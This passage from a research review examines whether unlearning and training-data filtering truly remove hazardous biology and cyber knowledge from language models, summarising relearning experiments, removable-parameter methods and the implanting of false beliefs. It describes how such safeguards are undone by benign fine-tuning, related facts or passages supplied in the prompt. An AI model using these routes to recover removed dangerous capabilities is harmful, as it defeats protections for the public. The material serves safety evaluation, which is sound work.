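Entropy is 0 when the model is certain. Wei and colleagues kept a related fact if the model answered "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1, which allows the probability of "Yes" to be as low as 0.5. They then gave these facts to a stronger language model, which rated how well it could infer the target from them on a scale of 0 to 5. They measured unlearning success as the relative drop in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 would score 0.6.

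In one case, a model had unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Entropy for that fact rose from 0.25 to 1.13, enough to count as forgotten. But the model retained two related facts, that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Their entropies had risen to 0.51 and 0.44, which means that the model still gave "Yes" a probability of roughly 0.9. The judge could still infer the unlearned fact from these two.

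When Wei and colleagues counted related facts instead of checking only the target fact, measured unlearning success was at least 20 percent lower in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and settings, and over 30 percent lower in more than half. The gap was usually smallest where unlearning had also badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighboring facts, because the model had less left from which to infer the target.

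Unlearning also looked more successful when Wei and colleagues used a stricter confidence cutoff, keeping only related facts that the model was surer of. This is probably because unlearning makes the model less sure of neighboring facts too, so a strict cutoff discards facts that are still usable. Several uncertain facts can together make an answer easy to recover. For example, if an inference needs two facts, and each independently has a 0.7 chance of being right, it works 49 percent of the time. With three independent routes like this to the same answer, at least one works 87 percent of the time.

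The judge in this study was a stronger model that was given all the clues. The scores therefore measure what a capable adversary could infer, which may be more than the unlearned model could infer on its own. For dangerous knowledge, the adversary's ability is usually what matters, and it depends on the unlearned model's confidence in the surrounding facts as well as in the forbidden one.

### Hazardous knowledge in current models

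RMU, the unlearning method released with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, brought early models' accuracy on it close to chance. Jin and colleagues ran RMU and eight other methods on three 2026 models with at least 26 billion parameters each. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after this fine-tuning.

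| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| GradDiff | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |

RMU looked successful at first, but fine-tuning on data without any biology restored most of the accuracy RMU had removed, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. NPO's scores hardly moved because it had removed little. Cybersecurity scores rebounded less. In Qwen3.5, for example, RMU's score rose from 27.5 to 40.6 percent, while the original model scored 55.3 percent after the same fine-tuning.

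Gradient ascent reduced Qwen3.5's biology score to 25.0 percent, exactly chance, but its general knowledge score also fell from 82.4 to 28.1 percent. Low WMDP accuracy therefore isn't enough to show selective forgetting, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from its own tests.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't have hidden knowledge of something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about hazardous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version, they removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

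The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On the biology questions asked without visible options, they scored around chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens), and they still resisted recovery of the knowledge more than models with safeguards added after training did. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a safeguard that works by scrambling activations.

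As in the Korean experiment, a low probability after an intervention is therefore a poor guide to how durable the change is. The filtering test is limited, however, because even the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, far below current models. It therefore had less knowledge of hazardous biology to lose.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user provides. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Scrambling the models' activations prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages.

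The main difficulty in filtering is deciding what to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Token filtering made the largest model about 7,000 times less compute-efficient at learning medicine, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The effect grew with model size.

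### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets a model learn the dangerous material, but only in parts that developers can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. Training on text labeled as biology changed only those parameters. The researchers switched them off during training on text labeled as unrelated, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

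This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. A dangerous document that a filter misses can change parameters throughout the model, but here unlabeled biology text mostly changed the reserved parameters, because they already specialized in biology. Roland and colleagues found the same advantage with a related design that adds a small removable module for each subject. They measured a model's remaining knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that subject equally well. With half the labels missing, the figure was 60 percent for removable modules and 85 percent for filtering. With complete labels, the modules closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

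How durable these methods look depends heavily on the test. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to about a billion parameters on web pages and removed medicine. They also tried suppressing medicine during training by taking one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Both teams counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model.

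| Method | Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine (Glarou and Jaggi, largest model) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | – |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | – | 2.09 million |

Filtering took about seven times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU in the first study, but fine-tuning undid it almost immediately in the second. The RMU figures aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. Their measure may also make recovery look easier than it is, because it uses the loss on medical papers, which a model can lower partly by learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on the facts.

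Plain gradient ascent worked surprisingly well during training, given that its updates are weak on near-certain answers. A model trained on filtered text hasn't become very confident about medicine, so this weakness may matter less. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test that explanation.

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds removable parts to models that have already been trained. It works on models that divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them. Qwen3.5 scored 32.4 percent on the WMDP biology questions after REX. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 42.8 percent, whereas the same fine-tuning brought the score after RMU back to 78.3 percent. The removal was less durable in Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent.

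However, REX had an advantage in this comparison. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back during fine-tuning to absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned, then removed them again. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads it doesn't have those experts. The result shows that a developer can keep training a model without restoring the knowledge, but not that the model would resist an attacker.

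No method helps much against someone who has the withheld data and enough computing power to train on it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a protein model pretrained on filtered data showed no measurable disadvantage on viruses after training on the withheld data.

### Replacing dangerous knowledge with falsehoods

Developers could overwrite dangerous knowledge with falsehoods instead of erasing it. This looks promising because Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods were easy to implant and often survived challenges. A model is probably also unsure of many specialist details, which should make them easier to overwrite than the law of gravity.

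O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on false documents about hazardous biology, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They had another language model rewrite a collection of roughly 24,000 hazardous-biology documents in two ways, once with subtle errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with radical changes to the content. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training. Models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material afterward, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

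They suggest two reasons. Even false biology text may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the test. The errors also probably didn't form a consistent false picture, because the researchers rewrote each document separately. By contrast, for each false claim, Slocum and colleagues had based tens of thousands of documents on a single description. Doing this for a whole field would require a huge amount of text, and the false claims would have to agree with one another.

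A false detail is easy to implant when it fits the model's other knowledge, but a skilled user may be able to use that knowledge to notice the error and correct it. Changing the surrounding knowledge as well would make the falsehood less plausible and harder to implant. The falsehood would also mislead honest users, such as a doctor or a safety inspector, by giving them a confident wrong answer, whereas a refusal would at least prompt them to look elsewhere.

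A high probability for the false answer wouldn't show that the edit had removed the true one, since edited models often revert to the old answer in a new context. Evaluators would have to test for the true answer directly, with the same methods they use for any other kind of unlearning.

### What a confidence score can tell an evaluator

If a model still gives a hazardous answer with a probability of 0.9 after unlearning, the removal has failed and there is no need to test further. A low probability is less informative, because it could mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model is refusing, that its activations are being redirected or that the prompt was badly chosen. On four-option questions, an accuracy well below the 25 percent expected from guessing is suspicious, because a model can only avoid the right answer consistently if it can recognize it.

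Before removal, confidence scores can identify the hazardous answers a model gives readily, which the forget set should include at a minimum. A low score isn't a reason to leave an item out, since people can infer a hazardous answer from related facts that have lower scores. Confidence is also a poor way to set priorities, because the facts with the highest scores are likely to be textbook knowledge that harmless work depends on, while the details that make a capability dangerous may be obscure and have low scores.

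Confidence can also help a developer choose a method. If the hazardous answers include near-certain tokens, the developer should avoid a loss function that makes training stall on them. But confidence scores can't yet reliably predict how much training removal will take, even for single facts.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a demanding standard for verifying removal: restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A model trained on filtered data can serve as the comparison. RMU did badly by this standard in the Wikipedia experiment, where undoing it took far less training than undoing filtering. Training a comparison model is expensive, and developers of the largest models may be able to afford one only at a smaller scale.

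The right test also depends on what access people will have to the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a low probability of dangerous output offers little reassurance without a relearning test. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't allow fine-tuning, suppression is more useful, and the success rate over many attempts with varied prompts is a better guide to the risk. Those attempts should include search tools or supplied documents if real users will have them, because a model can make good use of a text about a subject even if it can't answer questions on that subject without one.
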